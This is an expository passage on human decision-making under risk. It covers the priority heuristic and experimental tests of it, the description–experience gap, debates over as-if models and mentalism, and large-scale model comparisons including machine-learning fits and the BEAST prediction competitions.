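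A decision method can also fall between using all the information fully and ignoring most of it. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best and equal weighting are extreme cases of a statistical method that starts with strong assumptions about the cues and revises them in light of the data. In all their simulations, an intermediate version of this method beat both the heuristics and ordinary regression. So it seems better to give weak evidence a little weight than to give it none, at least for someone who can do the calculations, though take-the-best is still a good rule for someone who can't.

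None of this shows that people use these rules. Simulations can establish that a heuristic performs well, but only experiments can establish that people use it, as the psychologist Klaus Fiedler (2010) points out in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*.

### The priority heuristic

Take-the-best is for questions that have a correct answer. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a similar rule for choosing between gambles. For two gambles that each have two possible outcomes and no losses, the person takes these steps:

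1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble that is less likely to pay its minimum.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

A tenth of the largest gain is an aspiration level like Simon's, a difference big enough to settle the choice. People are assumed to round it to a convenient number such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50. If the largest gain is $4,000, a tenth of it is $400, which rounds to $500.

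The heuristic predicts the common-ratio switch:

| | $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gains | $3,000 and $0. The difference is more than $500, so take the $3,000. | $0 and $0. No difference, so continue. |
| Probabilities of the minimum | Not needed | 75% and 80%. The difference is less than 10 points, so continue. |
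| Maximum gains | Not needed | $3,000 and $4,000. Take the chance of $4,000. |

The majority made these choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. According to the priority heuristic, people take the $3,000 in the first pair because the other option might leave them with nothing. In the second pair, either option might leave them with nothing, and the chances of that are too similar to matter.

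For losses, people compare the minimum losses first and prefer the smaller one. Someone who must either lose $95 or take a 95% chance of losing $100 therefore gambles, because they might lose nothing. With gains of the same size, they take the certain $95. When the chance of winning or losing $100 is only 5% and the sure sum is $5, neither of the first two comparisons decides the choice. The person then compares the largest sums at stake, and so gambles on the gain but accepts the certain loss. These comparisons produce the fourfold pattern without using decision weights.

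The heuristic also predicts something that prospect theory rules out. In 1969 Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from this list:

- A: a 29% chance of $5.00
- B: a 33% chance of $4.75
- C: a 38% chance of $4.50
- D: a 42% chance of $4.25
- E: a 46% chance of $4.00

The odds of neighbouring gambles differ by 4 or 5 points, so someone using the heuristic chooses the larger prize: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the odds of A and E differ by 17 points, so they choose E over A, and their preferences form a cycle. Tversky's participants preferred A to B in 65% of choices, B to C in 73%, C to D in 73% and D to E in 75%, but A to E in only 37%. These figures may not be typical, because Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of 18 for showing this tendency in an earlier session.

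Like prospect theory, the heuristic is compatible with both causal and evidential reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the minimum gains are $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and that difference is tiny next to a million. The next comparison is between the probabilities of getting the minimum. On an evidential reading these are 1% and 99%, so the person takes one box. On a causal reading they are equal, since the contents don't depend on the choice. The person then compares the maximum gains and takes both boxes. (The heuristic's authors wouldn't apply it here, since they exclude choices where one option is clearly better.)

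### Where the rule came from, and where it fails

Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps on earlier research and an experiment with 41 students. The earlier research suggested that people care more about outcomes than about odds, and that, being cautious about gains, they look at the worst outcome first. To find out what people look at second, the experimenters used gambles that all had a worst outcome of €0. In one question, 88% of the students preferred a 50% chance of €500 to a 10% chance of €2,500. Across four such questions, the students chose the gamble with the better odds 81% of the time.

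The finished heuristic predicted the majority's choice in all 14 problems taken from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. Across 260 problems from four sources, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 77% for prospect theory. It also makes more specific predictions than expected utility theory, because it predicts which gamble most people will take in each pair, while expected utility theory only rules out certain combinations of choices. However, the heuristic has no adjustable numbers, so it can't explain why a minority chooses differently.

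The heuristic fails badly when one gamble is much better than the other. Given a 74% chance of 88 points or an 86% chance of 19, someone following it would take the 19, because the chances of winning nothing differ by 12 percentage points. Most people took the chance of 88. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore restrict the heuristic to difficult choices, where one gamble's average payout is no more than about twice the other's. But people would then need a way to tell when to use it. If they estimated both averages first, they would be doing the calculation the heuristic is supposed to spare them. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that people might instead look for a glaring difference between the options, and use the heuristic only if they don't find one.

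The wording of a gamble also matters in ways the heuristic can't explain. Michael Birnbaum asked people to choose between two urns of 100 marbles:

- Urn A: 85 marbles worth $100, 10 worth $50 and 5 worth $50
- Urn B: 85 marbles worth $100, 10 worth $100 and 5 worth $7

In Birnbaum's experiment, 63% of participants chose urn B over urn A. When he combined the marbles with the same prize, so that A had 15 worth $50 and B had 95 worth $100, only 20% chose B. Anyone using the priority heuristic would choose A both times, because A's minimum prize is $50 and B's is $7. Cumulative prospect theory can't explain the change either, since it gives an urn the same value whether or not the marbles are combined.

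### Testing the steps

A process model predicts more than the final choice. If people stop as soon as they find a large enough difference, they should decide faster when the first comparison is enough than when they need all three. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students on 40 choices each. With two-outcome gambles, the median time was 9.3 seconds when one comparison should have been enough and 10.1 seconds when the choice required three. With five-outcome gambles, the times were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds.

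The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence for the heuristic. The choices that require three comparisons are also those with the most similar gambles, and people take longer over close decisions whatever method they use. When the average payouts were far apart, the difference shrank to 0.4 seconds and was no longer statistically significant. Fiedler reports that Shahar Ayal and Guy Hochman later found that models in which people trade off outcomes against odds predicted response times better.

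Fiedler's own experiment tested whether people ignore the odds when the heuristic implies that they should. Fifty participants each made 32 choices, which Fiedler presented as bets on horses. For example, one bet might offer a 50% chance of €70 and otherwise €20, and the other a 10% chance of €47 and otherwise €30. The minimums differ by €10, a seventh of the largest prize, which is more than enough for someone using the heuristic to take the second bet without considering the odds.

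People mostly did the opposite. In pairs where the minimums differed by a seventh of the largest prize, they chose the riskier bet 61% of the time when its chance of paying its top prize was slightly better, and 88% of the time when that chance was 40 percentage points better. Over all the pairs, the heuristic predicted 53% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better when Fiedler looked only at pairs with similar average payouts, the kind it is meant for. Brandstätter and colleagues had warned that anyone can design problems to defeat a given model, and Fiedler did design these. But they also represent a common type of decision, accepting a somewhat worse outcome for a better chance of a good one.

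Researchers have also recorded what people look at before they choose. One method hides each prize and probability behind its own box on a computer screen, and people open the boxes with the mouse. Someone calculating expected utility should look back and forth between each prize and its probability, while someone using the priority heuristic should compare the same feature across the two gambles, first the minimum prizes and then the probabilities. *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, by Johnson and two colleagues (2008), found that people often moved between a prize and its probability, which the heuristic doesn't explain. Of 28 tests in the paper, 11 came out as the heuristic predicts, three came out the opposite way, and 14 showed no significant difference.

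Thorsten Pachur and the three researchers who proposed the heuristic replied in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013). They argued that every model departs from the data somewhere, so the fair test is whether a rival does better. They compared the heuristic with a general model of weighing and adding. The heuristic better predicted the order in which people opened the boxes, but neither model predicted how often people opened each one, which depended mostly on how similar the gambles were. In a second experiment, people seemed to use the heuristic more on difficult choices and to make more trade-offs on easy ones.

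Cameras that follow people's eyes have not settled the dispute. Pachur and colleagues describe a study by Yin Su and others in which people looked at gambles quite differently when choosing freely and when following instructions to multiply and add. This is good evidence that they don't normally multiply and add, at least not deliberately. But Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, found that people mostly looked from one part of a gamble to another part of the same gamble. They also looked longer at an outcome if it was large or likely, as one would expect if they were weighing outcomes by their odds. (This Fiedler is Susann, not Klaus.)

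Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, found patterns that fit neither account. Eye movements hardly changed during a choice or from one choice to another, except that people looked for longer when the gambles were similar and looked increasingly at the gamble they would choose. How much someone looked at a gamble helped predict their choice even after the researchers controlled for the prizes and odds.

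The tests are strong evidence against the priority heuristic as a general description of how people choose between gambles. People use information that the heuristic leaves out, and they don't reliably look at information in the order it specifies. But they do sometimes compare gambles feature by feature, which prospect theory doesn't predict.

### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, people could read the prizes and the odds. Outside the laboratory, they often have only their own experience, as when a commuter chooses between two routes. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations, using gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's. Some participants read a description of the gambles, while others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid before making a single choice that counted.

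| Choice | Took the riskier option after reading the odds | Took the riskier option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |

Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap. People who sampled chose as if unlikely outcomes mattered less than their odds warrant, whereas in prospect theory they matter more. In the first two rows, the common-ratio switch is reversed.

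Part of the reason is that the typical participant sampled only about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a prize that comes up 10% of the time. Participants may therefore have weighed the evidence they had sensibly. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

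Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, studied a form of the gap that small samples do little to explain. They tested 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan, Morocco and the United States. Participants first learned about eight symbols, which always appeared in the same pairs. In some pairs, one symbol had a 75% chance of paying 10 points and the other had a 25% chance. The other pairs had the same 75% and 25% chances, but the prize was 1 point. After each of 120 choices, participants saw what both symbols had paid.

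The researchers then put the symbols in new pairs and stopped showing the results. One pair consisted of the symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points and the symbol with a 75% chance of 1 point. The first gives 2.5 points on average and the second 0.75, but participants chose the first just 33% of the time. When they later saw the same choice with the prizes and odds written out, about 60% chose the better option.

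The likely explanation is context dependence, in which the value of an option varies with the other options or the setting in which it appears. Participants seem to have learned how good each symbol was compared with its partner. The symbol worth 2.5 points had usually been the worse of its pair, and the one worth 0.75 had usually been the better. This way of learning worked well while the pairs stayed the same, and people picked the better symbol about 80% of the time whether the prize was 10 points or 1. It led to poor choices only when the pairs changed, much as Simon's account of simple rules would suggest. Context dependence is a problem for expected utility theory, in which an option's value doesn't depend on which options it was previously paired with.

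People in all 11 countries showed this pattern, but their attitudes to written gambles differed much more. In those choices, 10 points counted an estimated 2.8 times as much as 1 point for the median Chilean participant. A 25% chance of 10 points was therefore worth 0.7, slightly less than a 75% chance of 1 point (0.75). For the median Israeli participant, 10 points counted an estimated 6.2 times as much, so the same chance was worth 1.55. These estimates were almost unrelated to how strongly the same people showed context dependence when they learned from experience.

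Anllo and colleagues conclude that context dependence is a stable feature of human thinking, while choices from descriptions depend more on culture. There is strong evidence that context dependence occurs in every country tested, but less that its size is the same everywhere, because there were only about 50 people per country and one test for differences between countries was borderline significant. Nearly all the participants were also young and university-educated, so they may have been more alike than the general populations of their countries.

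### Repairing expected utility

Berg and Gigerenzer argue that prospect theory belongs to a long "repair program" for Pascal's calculation, which multiplies payoffs by probabilities and adds up the results. Bernoulli replaced the payoffs with utilities, and Kahneman and Tversky transformed the probabilities, but they all kept the multiplying and adding. Berg and Gigerenzer think that if people are unlikely to do this calculation, they are even less likely to transform the probabilities with a complicated formula first. On this view, economists who defend prospect theory for its psychological realism are relying on the same as-if argument as Friedman and Savage.

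They also object that economists judge such theories by how well they fit choices already made. Extra adjustable numbers always improve that fit, so this is another case of overfitting. In one set of 100 random gambles, prospect theory matched 99% of the majority choices when Brandstätter and colleagues estimated its numbers from those same choices, but predicted only 82% on average when they used numbers estimated from other experiments.

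The charge is fair about prospect theory's multiplying and adding, but not about its reference point, which does seem to be part of how people think. A theory may also be correct even if it began as a repair of an earlier one. In many of the decisions Berg and Gigerenzer care about most, such as whom to marry, people know neither the odds nor all of their options, so the priority heuristic is no more useful than prospect theory.

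Ecological rationality is also harder to apply to gambles than to guesses about which city is larger because, as Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledge, preferences have no external standard of accuracy. Nothing outside the person makes it correct to prefer $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If success means earning the most money over many choices with known odds, the best rule is to choose the gamble with the highest average payout. If it means satisfying the person's own preferences, we can't judge a rule without knowing what those preferences are.

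### Whether the heuristics are as-if models too

Ivan Moscati, an economist who works on the philosophy of decision theory, replies that the priority heuristic has the same problem. Before using it, people would have to check that neither gamble is clearly superior, which could mean calculating and comparing average payouts. They would then have to subtract one gamble's minimum payout from the other's and compare the result with a tenth of the largest prize. Moscati doubts that most people can do this reliably, and says we don't notice ourselves doing it. Experiments also suggest that people pay attention to outcomes the heuristic leaves out. Simpler rules, such as always choosing the gamble with the highest minimum payout, would be easy to follow but predict choices poorly.

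Moscati concludes that all the current models are as-if models, and doesn't consider this a flaw. The models provide stories about how choices come about, and in Moscati's view these stories don't have to be true to help researchers organise their findings and ask what would happen if something changed.

Moscati's arguments are stronger on the preliminary check, which is the vaguest part of the theory, and on the information that people are supposed to ignore than on the other points. Seeing that $3,000 is more than a tenth of $4,000 isn't difficult, and people's impressions of their own reasoning are poor evidence either way, as the studies of radiologists showed.

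But a model that describes the mental steps wrongly is still different from one that makes no claim about them. Brandstätter and colleagues specified which comparison people make first and when they stop, so other researchers could test the heuristic by measuring response times and eye movements. It did badly, which suggests that it is a false process model, at least for many choices. Moscati also argues that calling a calculation "unconscious" is just a roundabout way of calling it as-if, since only the choices it predicts could support it. This overlooks response times and eye movements, which are evidence about steps that people can't report and could in principle support an unconscious process as well as count against one.

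### Behaviourism and mentalism

The dispute is partly about what words like "preference" and "belief" refer to in a theory of choice. Behaviourists in economics, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, hold that economists should study only what people choose. On a milder version of this view, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that they choose tea when they could have either. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind that help cause choices.

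Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended mentalism in 2016 by appealing to scientific practice. They argued that if our best theory in a field refers to a certain kind of thing, we should accept, at least for now, that such things exist. Physicists treat electrons this way. The best theories of choice refer to preferences and beliefs, so we should treat these as real too.

Moscati also rejects behaviourism. Economists often ask what someone would choose if their beliefs or tastes were different, which makes little sense if beliefs and tastes are just names for choices. But Moscati thinks the argument for realism fails because there is no single best theory of choice. Expected utility theorists explain choices by preferences, Gigerenzer's group explains them by heuristics, and other psychologists explain them by personality, intelligence or emotion. If we believed in everything each successful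 theory refers to, we would have to accept incompatible accounts of the same mind. Moscati therefore favours "as-if mentalism", which keeps the mental vocabulary without assuming that it refers to anything real.

The priority heuristic, expected utility theory and prospect theory all require people to want money and believe the stated odds. They differ over what people do with these beliefs and desires, and sometimes over whether each gamble has an overall value before the person compares it with another. Dietrich and List's argument therefore gives some support to the reality of beliefs and basic desires, because all three theories need them. It gives much less support to utilities, decision weights or a threshold of one tenth, because each appears in only some of the theories.

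## Whether one rule or several predict human choices best

Most of the experiments so far used problems chosen to make a point. Kahneman and Tversky looked for gambles where people's choices would violate expected utility theory, and Klaus Fiedler did the same for the priority heuristic. A fairer test is to fit all the theories to the same large set of choices and see how well each predicts other choices. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2015, and different theories have predicted best in different comparisons. Some comparisons tested predictions of what share of a group would take each gamble, and others tested predictions of individual people's choices.

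### Finding the best version of each theory

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared theories on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in any earlier data set.

Expected utility theory doesn't specify the shape of the utility curve. If a researcher tries a logarithm and it predicts badly, the fault could lie with the theory or only with the logarithm. Peterson and colleagues got around this by having a neural network learn the curve. A neural network is a statistical model with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes to reduce prediction errors, and it can approximate almost any curve. In the expected utility model, the network turned each prize into a utility. The model then calculated each gamble's expected utility, V, in the usual way and predicted that

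share choosing A = e^(η·V(A)) / (e^(η·V(A)) + e^(η·V(B)))

The number η represents how reliably people take the gamble with the higher value. If it is 0, they choose at random.

The researchers then removed the restrictions one at a time. For prospect theory, a second network learned a decision weight for each probability. In the next model, a network could value each gamble in any way, not only by multiplying and adding, as long as it ignored the other gamble. In the last, "context-dependent" model, the network received both gambles at once and predicted the choice directly. This model allows almost any pattern of choices, including preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

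Peterson and colleagues tuned each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on roughly 1,000 others. They reported how often four of the models correctly predicted which gamble most people took:

| Model | What the networks could learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One utility curve and one weighting curve | 82.3% |
| Context-dependent | Any pattern in the two gambles | 84.8% |
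| Mixture | Two utility curves, two weighting curves and when to use each | 84.2% |

These gaps are small. In a thousand new problems, prospect theory would get about 9 more right than expected utility theory, and the unrestricted network about 34 more. Someone who only wants to know which gamble most people will take loses little by using expected utility theory with a well-chosen curve. This accuracy doesn't make the theory nearly true, because the theories agree on most pairs of gambles, and a theory can predict most choices correctly without being able to explain the common-ratio switch.

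The percentages also don't capture some of the differences between the models. If 60% of people take gamble A, a model that predicts 55% and one that predicts 95% both count as correct. For this reason, Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. On that measure, the biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Dropping the multiplying and adding also helped more than prospect theory's weighting curve had. Plonsky and Erev, in *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), took this to show that theories like prospect theory go wrong by assuming that people value each option in isolation.

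The mixture model was meant to match the unrestricted network while being something people could understand. One of its learned utility curves treated gains and losses alike, and the other showed loss aversion. One weighting curve left probabilities unchanged, and the other overweighted small ones. Training had thus roughly reproduced expected utility theory and prospect theory. Two further networks took both gambles as input and set the blend of curves, based mostly on the largest and smallest prizes and how much the prizes varied.

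The researchers fitted the model to group shares, so this result does not prove that people switch between rules. If 60% of people take a gamble, each person might be blending two rules, or some might always use one rule and the rest the other. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the model to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. So the mixture has a modest advantage even within a single person's choices.

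### How many people were guessing

Peterson's participants did the task online, and a later study suggests that many of them weren't paying much attention. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained one network on choices made in laboratories at two Israeli universities. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points for new laboratory problems, but by about 17 points for the online ones. Networks trained on the online choices also predicted the laboratory choices badly. If the two groups had chosen the same way, networks trained on the much larger online data set should have predicted both well.

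The groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better than the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In the laboratory, usually between 84% and 100% of people took the better gamble in such pairs, compared with between 62% and 97% online.

Thomas and colleagues could reproduce much of the difference by adding noise to the laboratory network's predictions. In their best-fitting model, 27.6% of the online participants guessed. The others chose as laboratory participants would, but less reliably, with the log odds of their choices multiplied by 0.62. If 95% of people in the laboratory would take a gamble, the model predicts that 86% of the online participants who don't guess would take it, and 76% of all online participants. These changes reduced the laboratory network's typical error on the online problems from 16 points to 12, closing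 more than half of the gap between its error and that of the networks trained on those problems.

Some of what Peterson's unrestricted network learned may therefore have been about attention. A model needs information about both gambles to identify one as clearly better, and the unrestricted network could then learn how often online participants miss this. Peterson and colleagues reported that such pairs were among those where the simpler theories fell furthest behind, and they built a fixed error rate for them into the mixture model. But this noise only pulls the shares towards 50% without changing which gamble is more popular, so it probably matters less for the percentages in the table than for the squared errors.

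### Imagining a few outcomes

The most successful rival to prospect theory in these comparisons is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. Ido Erev and colleagues developed it for a prediction competition in 2015. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for choosing option A over option B:

[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + error > 0

EV is the expected value, the average payout that Pascal would have calculated. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines for each option. Each time, the person uses one of four "sampling tools", and uses the same one for both options. The common-ratio gambles show how the tools differ:

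| Tool | What the person imagines | $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes at the stated odds | Averages of $3,000 and $3,200: favours the $4,000 | Averages of $750 and $800: favours the $4,000 |
| Uniform | Every listed outcome as equally likely | $3,000 and $2,000: favours the $3,000 | $1,500 and $2,000: favours the $4,000 |
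| Pessimistic | The worst outcome | $3,000 and $0: favours the $3,000 | $0 and $0: favours neither |
| Sign | Only whether they win or lose | Wins 100% and 80% of the time: favours the $3,000 | Wins 25% and 20% of the time: favours the $3,000 |

In the first pair, the gamble's expected value is $200 higher, but three of the four tools favour the certain $3,000, two of them by $1,000 or more. In the second pair, only the sign tool favours the safer option. The model therefore predicts that many people will make the common-ratio switch, even though nobody in it transforms a probability or a prize. Because each person imagines only a few outcomes, two people with the same tastes can choose differently.

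The person also imagines similar luck for both options, so a good outcome for one tends to come with a good outcome for the other. This makes the value of an option depend on what the person would miss by choosing it, which is the kind of context dependence that Peterson's results suggest.

Anyone could enter the 2015 competition. The organisers published the results of one experiment, and entrants had to predict how people would choose in a second experiment with different problems. The best of three versions of cumulative prospect theory had 87% more error than BEAST. Nobody submitted prospect theory to the 2018 competition, but the organisers fitted it themselves and found that its error was about twice BEAST's.

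An early account of that competition, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), compared several theories on 48 problems with known odds. It converted each theory's error into the number of people one would have to observe for the average of their choices to predict the next person's choice as well as the theory did. That number was about 15 for BEAST, about 7 for prospect theory and less than one for the priority heuristic. Their typical errors were 10, 14 and 49 percentage points, respectively.

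The priority heuristic scores so badly partly because it predicts that everyone will make the same choice, which is heavily penalized whenever people are divided. Prospect theory had the same problem until the researchers added random error to it. The heuristic is also intended only for difficult choices. The comparison with prospect theory is fairer because prospect theory has that error term and the researchers fitted it to the same kind of problem, whereas they fitted BEAST to a wider range of tasks.

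The winning entry in 2018 combined BEAST with machine learning. A program took BEAST's predictions and features such as the difference in average payouts as inputs, and learned to correct the predictions. In the final version of the paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Plonsky and colleagues report that this hybrid also predicted choices in two large data sets better than neural networks and dozens of existing theories. According to the 2019 account, though, the hybrid's predictions in the competition correlated at 0.96 with those of BEAST alone, and a model based on BEAST without machine learning came second by a tiny margin.

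Erev and others who worked on BEAST also organised the competitions, but they tested entries on choices that entrants hadn't seen, which limits any advantage BEAST could have had. In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations and the Potential Benefit* (2026), Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan argue that BEAST succeeds because people don't fully trust the odds they read. On this account, people behave as if the description reminded them of similar situations, and then do what worked in those. Someone who has often suffered losses they were told were unlikely might imagine the worst outcome even when an experimenter states the odds exactly.

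The idea that people choose by imagining outcomes is plausible, but the competitions didn't test it. BEAST could predict choices well even if nobody imagines any outcomes. Its expected value term fits this idea especially poorly, because people would have to multiply each payoff by its probability to calculate it. Agassi and Plonsky admit that the term is hard to justify, and they drop it in a revised model called AdaBEAST. In AdaBEAST, someone who imagines many outcomes at the stated odds will come close to the expected value without multiplying anything.

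### Predicting particular people

He, Analytis and Bhatia (2021), in *The Wisdom of Model Crowds*, reached a different conclusion about prospect theory. They compared 58 models on 19 existing datasets from more than 800 people. They fitted each model to some of a person's choices and used it to predict the same person's other choices. A version of cumulative prospect theory was the best single model, but averaging the predictions of several models could do better.

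He and his colleagues left out models that need simulations to make predictions, including BEAST. When Agassi and Plonsky added it, they found mistakes in the data. Three of the 19 data sets had mislabelled problems, and in a fourth, people had answered many of the same questions twice, so a model could be tested on choices it had already been fitted to. With these four removed, prospect theory still came first. AdaBEAST ranked fifth for gambles that could involve losses and tenth for gambles with only gains.

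Agassi and Plonsky then had the models predict the choices of people whose data the models had not used. For gambles with losses, BEAST and AdaBEAST moved into the top three, and neither differed statistically significantly from prospect theory. For gains, a different model came first, but its lead over AdaBEAST was not statistically significant. In the only two data sets where researchers had picked all the problems at random, AdaBEAST beat all 58 models even at predicting people whose data the models had used.

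Prospect theory's advantage in predicting people whose earlier choices are known may come from its flexibility. Given enough of someone's choices, a researcher can adjust the theory's curves to fit almost any consistent pattern, including habits that have nothing to do with distorted probabilities. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang showed in 2023 that the theory would have predicted well for nearly any pattern of choices that avoids clearly worse gambles. This flexibility helps in predicting a particular customer or patient, but it makes the theory's success poor evidence that it correctly describes how people choose.

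It may also be hard to predict choices much better than existing theories do. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) cites Fudenberg's earlier finding that, in one set of data on what people would pay for gambles, cumulative prospect theory accounted for almost all the variation that could be predicted from the prizes and odds. The unpredictable variation came from people's inconsistency. When several theories come this close to the limit, which one predicts best will depend on small things, such as which problems the researchers included.

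### Different people, different rules

A single theory may predict badly because people differ in how they choose. In 2022 Adrian Bruhin, Maha Manai and Luís Santos-Pinto used gambles like Allais's to try to separate people into three types, described by expected utility theory, prospect theory and salience theory. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer had proposed salience theory ten years earlier. In this theory, people give extra weight to the outcomes where the options differ most starkly. When they choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, the contrast between $3,000 and nothing stands out more than that between $4,000 and $3,000, so they take the certain sum.

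Prospect theory and salience theory explain many of the same choices, but they differ on whether it matters how the gambles are linked. Two gambles might depend on the same draw from an urn and pay the same amount if the ball is red, or each might have its own urn. Someone who follows prospect theory values each gamble separately, so they should make the same choice either way. Someone who follows salience theory will ignore the red balls when the gambles share a draw, because both options then pay the same, but not when the draws are separate.

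Bruhin and his co-authors estimated that 38% of their participants were best described by prospect theory, 34% by salience theory and 28% by expected utility theory. This roughly even split is a reason to doubt that everyone uses the same rule. But the method assigns every person to one of the theories the researchers included, so someone who chose as BEAST describes would still have ended up in one of the three groups. In 2010, Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper did a similar analysis with different gambles and without salience theory. They put about 80% of people in groups that distort probabilities and 20% in a group that hardly does. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to read the later figures as the shares of three natural kinds of people.

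The same person might also use different rules for different choices. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asked how few rules are enough to account for one person's choices. The list has six simple rules about the gambles:

- Take the option with the best worst outcome.
- Take the option with the best possible outcome.
- Take the option whose most likely outcome is better.
- Go by the outcomes with the starkest contrast (salience).
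- Avoid the option that could make you miss the most (regret).
- Avoid the option that could fall furthest below its most likely outcome (disappointment).

Two more rules are to take the left option and to take the right option. For each choice, Seror finds which rules would have led to it, then assigns the choices to as few rules as possible. The resulting index is close to 1 if a single rule can account for nearly all of a person's choices.

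Seror reports that three of the rules (most likely outcome, salience and regret) recover 82% of the pattern in the largest data set, from the 2018 competition. Salience alone recovers about 40%. The three rules explain much less than 82% of choices, because the 82% refers only to the part of the average score that the two left-or-right rules don't account for. Every possible choice fits one of those two rules, and the two alone produce an average score of about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual average was 0.545, and the part left over was only 0.028.

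The results were weaker in the other two data sets, where the average excess was 0.015 and 0.006. Seror describes the smaller excess as barely detectable. In the data set with an excess of 0.015, only 1.4% of people relied on the rules more than one would expect if each person had their own reference point for gains and losses, but in the largest data set, 53% relied on them more than BEAST predicts. Under a stricter test that accounted for the particular problems people got, the share whose choices cumulative prospect theory couldn't reproduce fell from about 62% to 23%. Seror's study gives some evidence that people use a few simple rules, but these rules explain only a small part of what people do.

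### Choosing a rule to save effort

In the 1980s the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people choose among decision rules by trading accuracy against effort. They measured a rule's effort by counting the elementary steps it takes, such as reading a number, comparing two numbers or multiplying them. Simple rules often did nearly as well as weighing everything, in far fewer steps, but which simple rule did well depended on the problem.

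Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who is also one of Peterson's co-authors, have developed this idea into a theory called resource rationality. According to the theory, people use the rule with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of using the rule

This standard counts the time and mental effort a decision takes against it, so a person who chooses lunch quickly and slightly unreliably can be more rational than one who spends an hour choosing.

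Edward Vul and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to mental sampling in 2014. Suppose one of two options is better, and each outcome a person imagines has a 70% chance of favouring it. Someone who imagines one outcome is right 70% of the time. Going by the majority of three raises this to 78%, and of five to 84%. Suppose also that the person is paid for each right choice, imagining each outcome takes two seconds, and the rest of each choice takes ten. Imagining one outcome per choice then leads to 210 right choices an hour, and imagining three leads to 176, so a person who looks careless on any single choice may be doing as well as possible overall.

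In one sense, the theory restores a single norm. People still maximise expected utility, but in choosing a rule rather than a gamble. This could explain why the same sensible person weighs the odds carefully in one case and ignores them in another.

But the norm has less power to predict at this level. If each choice in the example took a minute on top of the time spent sampling, the best number of outcomes to imagine would be five instead of one. A researcher who sees people imagine either number can therefore call it optimal by assuming suitable times for choosing and sampling. The researcher also decides which rules to assume people can use and which problems they are used to. With enough freedom over all three assumptions, a researcher could probably make almost any behaviour look optimal, just as one can always find utilities to fit a single choice.

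Choosing a rule is also a decision. If people had to calculate which rule to use, they would need a further rule for how carefully to do that, and so on. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this regress by proposing that people learn from experience which rules work in which kinds of problem. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found evidence of such learning in 2006. People who got feedback on their answers came to rely on one good cue where that worked best, and to weigh several cues where that worked better. This shows that people adapt their rules to the task, but not that they do so to save effort, because they would make the same change if they cared only about being right.

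The better tests vary how much people lose by taking time or making errors, instead of assuming it. Lieder and colleagues did this for anchoring in experiments published in 2018. They tested the theory that people start from an anchor and adjust away from it until further adjustment isn't worth the time. The theory predicts more bias when people lose more by taking time and less when they lose more by making errors, and the experiments confirmed both predictions.

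High stakes are a problem for the theory, however. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested students in Nairobi for anchoring, base-rate neglect and other common errors, and offered some of them more than a month's income for a right answer. The students took about 40% longer when the stakes were high, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. A resource rationalist can reply that these students didn't know a better rule, or that learning one would have taken even more effort. Both replies are reasonable, and the first is probably true. But if resource rationalists can count improvement as confirmation and also explain away its absence, then the theory's predictions depend mostly on which rules people know, and researchers have to find that out by other means.

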